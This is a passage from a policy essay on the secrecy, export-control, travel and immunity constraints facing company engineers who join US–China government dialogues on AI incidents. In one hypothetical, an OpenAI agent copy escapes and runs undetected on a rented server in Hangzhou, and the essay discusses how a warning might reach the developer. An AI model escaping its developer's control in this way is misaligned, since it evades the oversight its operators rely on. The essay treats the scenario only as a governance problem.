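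An engineer can disclose controlled information by honestly answering a reasonable question, and has only a second or two to notice that the subject has changed from an incident to a chip. A lawyer could cut the answer from a written reply, but the engineer can't take it back after saying it aloud, and the officials in the next seats may not know enough to interrupt. Wilful violations of export controls carry up to 20 years in prison, and BIS can impose civil penalties even for accidental ones.

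A delegation could lower the risk by agreeing with the company and an export lawyer on a list of facts the engineer may share. The engineer would answer from the list and ask for a break when a question went beyond it. But the more strictly the engineer kept to the list, the less the delegation would gain from having them in the room instead of on the phone.

### Remarks made in confidence

Executive Order 13526 also covers what the engineer hears from the other government. Its definition of foreign government information includes anything a foreign government provides in the expectation that the information, or its source, will stay confidential. Under the order, officials presume that unauthorised disclosure of this information would damage national security.

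A confidential remark becomes classified only when an authorised official classifies it. The presumption makes that easy, and Standard Form 312 binds the engineer until the official decides. The Chinese side may not need to ask for confidence, because a closed session implies it. After the September talks, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", which does not reveal what anyone said.

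This rule can work against the engineer's own company. Suppose an OpenAI engineer on the US delegation hears a Chinese official say in a closed session that a copy of an OpenAI agent has been running on a rented server in Hangzhou for nine days, and that Chinese investigators are watching it. OpenAI has not noticed the escape, and whatever let the agent out may still be letting others out. The engineer is not allowed to phone the office, even just to say "check the logs", because a call at that moment would reveal much of what the official had said.

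If OpenAI found the problem on its own, it could act freely, but the engineer could not steer colleagues towards it. A newspaper report would not release the engineer from this duty, since a leak does not declassify information. The order forbids officials to classify information to avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. However, they may classify it to protect what China shared in confidence, even if the secrecy harms OpenAI.

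Senior officials have more freedom than advisers to disclose what was said. The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An adviser who heard them agree would have needed permission to mention it before Bessent did, and would still need permission to describe the rest of the conversation.

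### Getting a warning to the company

The simplest way to warn OpenAI would be to ask the Chinese official for consent before the session ended, and to agree on the wording. China might well consent, because it presumably wants the escapes to stop. But it might refuse if its investigators hoped to learn more by watching the agent.

Without consent, officials could write a warning that left out the source. Intelligence agencies often put such a version at the bottom of a secret report, below a "tear line", so they can share that part more widely. For OpenAI, it might read, "Check for agents that have used expired passwords this month." The engineer should help draft it because they know what OpenAI's staff would need to look for, but an official should decide whether it reveals too much. China could still guess what had happened if the copy in Hangzhou lost its connection an hour later.

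Officials could also brief someone at OpenAI who has a clearance. That person could not repeat the secret to uncleared colleagues, who might be the only ones able to fix the fault, so OpenAI would probably also need the tear-line version. Another option is for the government to declassify the remark, preferably after consulting China. Officials' power to share classified information with uncleared people in an emergency would help if the agent threatened lives, but not if it was only copying files.

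Existing duties to warn do not fit this case well. A 2015 directive requires US intelligence agencies to warn people about impending threats of intentional killing, serious injury or kidnapping. The US government also has a process for deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw in its software, but the 2017 charter for that process allows agreements with foreign partners to limit what the government discloses.

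The two governments could avoid most of this by agreeing, when they set the rules for the incident channel, that either may tell a developer what the developer needs to know to stop the harm. Chinese officials would then know, before they spoke, what might reach OpenAI. The US–Soviet commission's rule that both sides must agree before publishing anything would be too strict here unless it made an exception for warnings.

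### China's secrecy law

Chinese delegates also have secrecy duties. China revised its Law on Guarding State Secrets in February 2024, effective 1 May. The law defines a state secret as a matter affecting national security or interests that only a limited group may know for a limited time. These matters include diplomacy, science and technology, and anything China has promised a foreign party it will keep secret. An American admission in a closed session could therefore become a Chinese state secret, and the United States could likewise classify a Chinese admission.

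The revision also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could have adverse effects if disclosed. The category is vague, so a cautious Chinese official might refuse to discuss how a ministry handles AI incidents even if nobody had classified the procedure.

The law divides people whose jobs involve state secrets into three classes, according to how sensitive their access is. Their employers must vet them and have them sign a promise of secrecy. They need approval to go abroad, and the authorities must refuse it if they believe the trip would endanger national security or cause major harm to national interests. For a period after leaving such a job, they may not freely take a new job or leave the country. Standard Form 312 also binds people for life, but it does not stop them from changing employers or travelling.

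These rules would apply to an engineer at DeepSeek only if the engineer's post involved state secrets. Building AI models would not be enough by itself, and outsiders cannot easily tell which posts involve state secrets.

### Travel limits and export controls

Some Chinese AI researchers reportedly face travel limits whether or not they hold state secrets. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a repost of a Globe and Mail article, notes earlier reports that Beijing had kept senior AI engineers from travelling because it feared Western companies would poach them. By late September the limits also covered spouses and children, according to *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026) in the Slovenian technology magazine Monitor. Founders of promising start-ups and leading researchers at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba needed Beijing's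 permission even for short private trips. There is no known official list of the people affected.

The Chinese border rules that took effect on 15 September are public. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that people who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security may have to stay in China for six months to three years after they return. The government can also stop people from leaving if they break technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. An engineer who disclosed too much at a session in Washington might therefore be unable to leave China for the next one.

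The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an AFP report, calls these rules sweeping. The Cyberspace Administration of China responded to such worries by saying the measures target people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers. Both descriptions may be fair, because the rules are broad and most people will never notice them. AI researchers have more reason to worry, since their ordinary work involves the technology the rules are meant to protect.

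On 16 October China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they involve models, agents and computing clusters, and that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. If the ministry treated a technical explanation as an export, a Chinese engineer would have the same trouble answering follow-up questions as the Google engineer with the unreleased chip.

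### Whether Chinese engineers could attend on equal terms

In July 2026 members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai. The commission's vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, said the group could not get many of the meetings it wanted, including with some of China's leading technology companies. *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that analysts saw this as a sign that Beijing was becoming more selective about AI diplomacy.

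The episode is weak evidence about the official dialogue. The commission was gathering material for a report on China's military, economic and technological development, and it arrived while the US was accusing the Chinese company Moonshot of misusing Anthropic's models. A Chinese company had little to gain from meeting it. The same company would have found it much harder to refuse if Beijing had invited it to help China's delegation.

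China has also described the dialogue in warmer terms, as reported in The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). But in May a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the planned talks "government-to-government", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. At Geneva in 2024 the ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the internet regulator. Geopolitechs mentions no companies on either side.

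The governments could easily agree to bring one company engineer each. Americans might object that the Chinese engineer would really be working for the state, because a 2017 law requires Chinese organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. Chinese officials have answered such complaints by noting that the same law requires intelligence agencies to respect people's rights. They could add that the American engineer would have signed a secrecy agreement with the US government and would also be speaking from an approved list.

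Neither engineer could speak freely in the room, so their positions there would be more alike than the American objection suggests. They would differ more afterwards, when the American could resign, move to another company and criticise the talks, as long as they kept the secrets. A Chinese engineer who displeased the authorities would have more to lose, and so more reason to give a safe answer. The US delegation should value the Chinese engineer's presence mainly for explanations it could check against logs or tests.

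Travel limits would probably not keep Chinese engineers out of official sessions, because Beijing is unlikely to choose someone for its delegation and then refuse them permission to leave. The limits do more damage to informal contact, such as conversations at conferences, though some of it continues. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that staff from Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026. They discussed Chinese research and whether countries might coordinate to slow the development of more powerful systems. Experts like these could help the two governments compare testing methods, but they could not explain what an Alibaba agent had done the night before.

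### Briefings before the trip

Before an American delegation leaves for China, security officials normally give its members a counter-intelligence briefing on how the other side might try to get information outside the session and what to do about it. Delegates usually leave their own phones and laptops at home and take devices with nothing sensitive on them. They should also assume that someone may be listening in hotel rooms, cars and restaurants. Shenzhen has no US consulate, so a delegation there would have to bring secure equipment for its private discussions or travel to the consulate in Hong Kong, about 30 kilometres away across a border checkpoint, or the one in Guangzhou, about 100 kilometres away.

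Engineers need particular advice on elicitation, the drawing out of information through ordinary conversation. One technique is to say something false and wait for a correction. A Chinese engineer might remark over dinner, "Of course, your monitor looks at all the sessions together," and an American who likes to be accurate might reply that it looks at them one at a time. The Chinese engineer might have meant nothing by it, so the briefing should teach delegates to avoid the subject rather than try to judge motives.

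Delegates with clearances already have to report their contacts. After the trip, officials should also ask delegates whom they met and what those people wanted to know. Chinese delegates can expect similar treatment, because rules issued in 2021 require Chinese organisations to brief staff on espionage before they go abroad and to interview them when they return. Precautions on both sides make it harder for engineers to build the trust they would need in an emergency, so the governments might set aside time for the engineers to talk to each other with officials present.

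### Legal protection in China

A private adviser cannot assume they have diplomatic immunity, because the treaty that protects embassy staff does not automatically cover short-term visitors. The 1969 Convention on Special Missions does cover visiting delegations, but neither the United States nor China has joined it. In 2018 the English Court of Appeal held that customary international law protects members of a visiting delegation from arrest and prosecution if the host government has accepted them as members, but that ruling does not bind Chinese courts.

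China's rules, which date from 1986, give necessary immunity to foreign officials who enter on a Chinese diplomatic visa, and to other visitors if the Chinese government agrees. An engineer whom the Treasury had appointed as a special government employee could try to qualify as an official, but one who was still only an OpenAI employee would need China's agreement. A US diplomatic or official passport does not confer immunity by itself. The State Department should therefore send China the engineer's name and get its written acceptance before the trip. This is especially important for engineers born in China, because Chinese officials may regard them as Chinese citizens.

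The protection mostly ends with the visit. Immunity for official acts normally continues, but Chinese police could still question the engineer about something else on a later trip. In July 2025 the US government confirmed that China had prevented a US Patent and Trademark Office employee from leaving after a private visit. China also barred Chenyue Mao, a Wells Fargo banker, from leaving that month, and its foreign ministry said Mao was involved in a criminal case.

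An engineer who returned to Shenzhen for a trade fair the next spring would still know what the US had been willing to accept, but would be travelling as a private citizen. If China detained them, the State Department could review the case under a 2020 law on Americans wrongfully held abroad, though this would not guarantee a quick release. A company that lends an engineer to the delegation may therefore have to stop sending that person to China on business.
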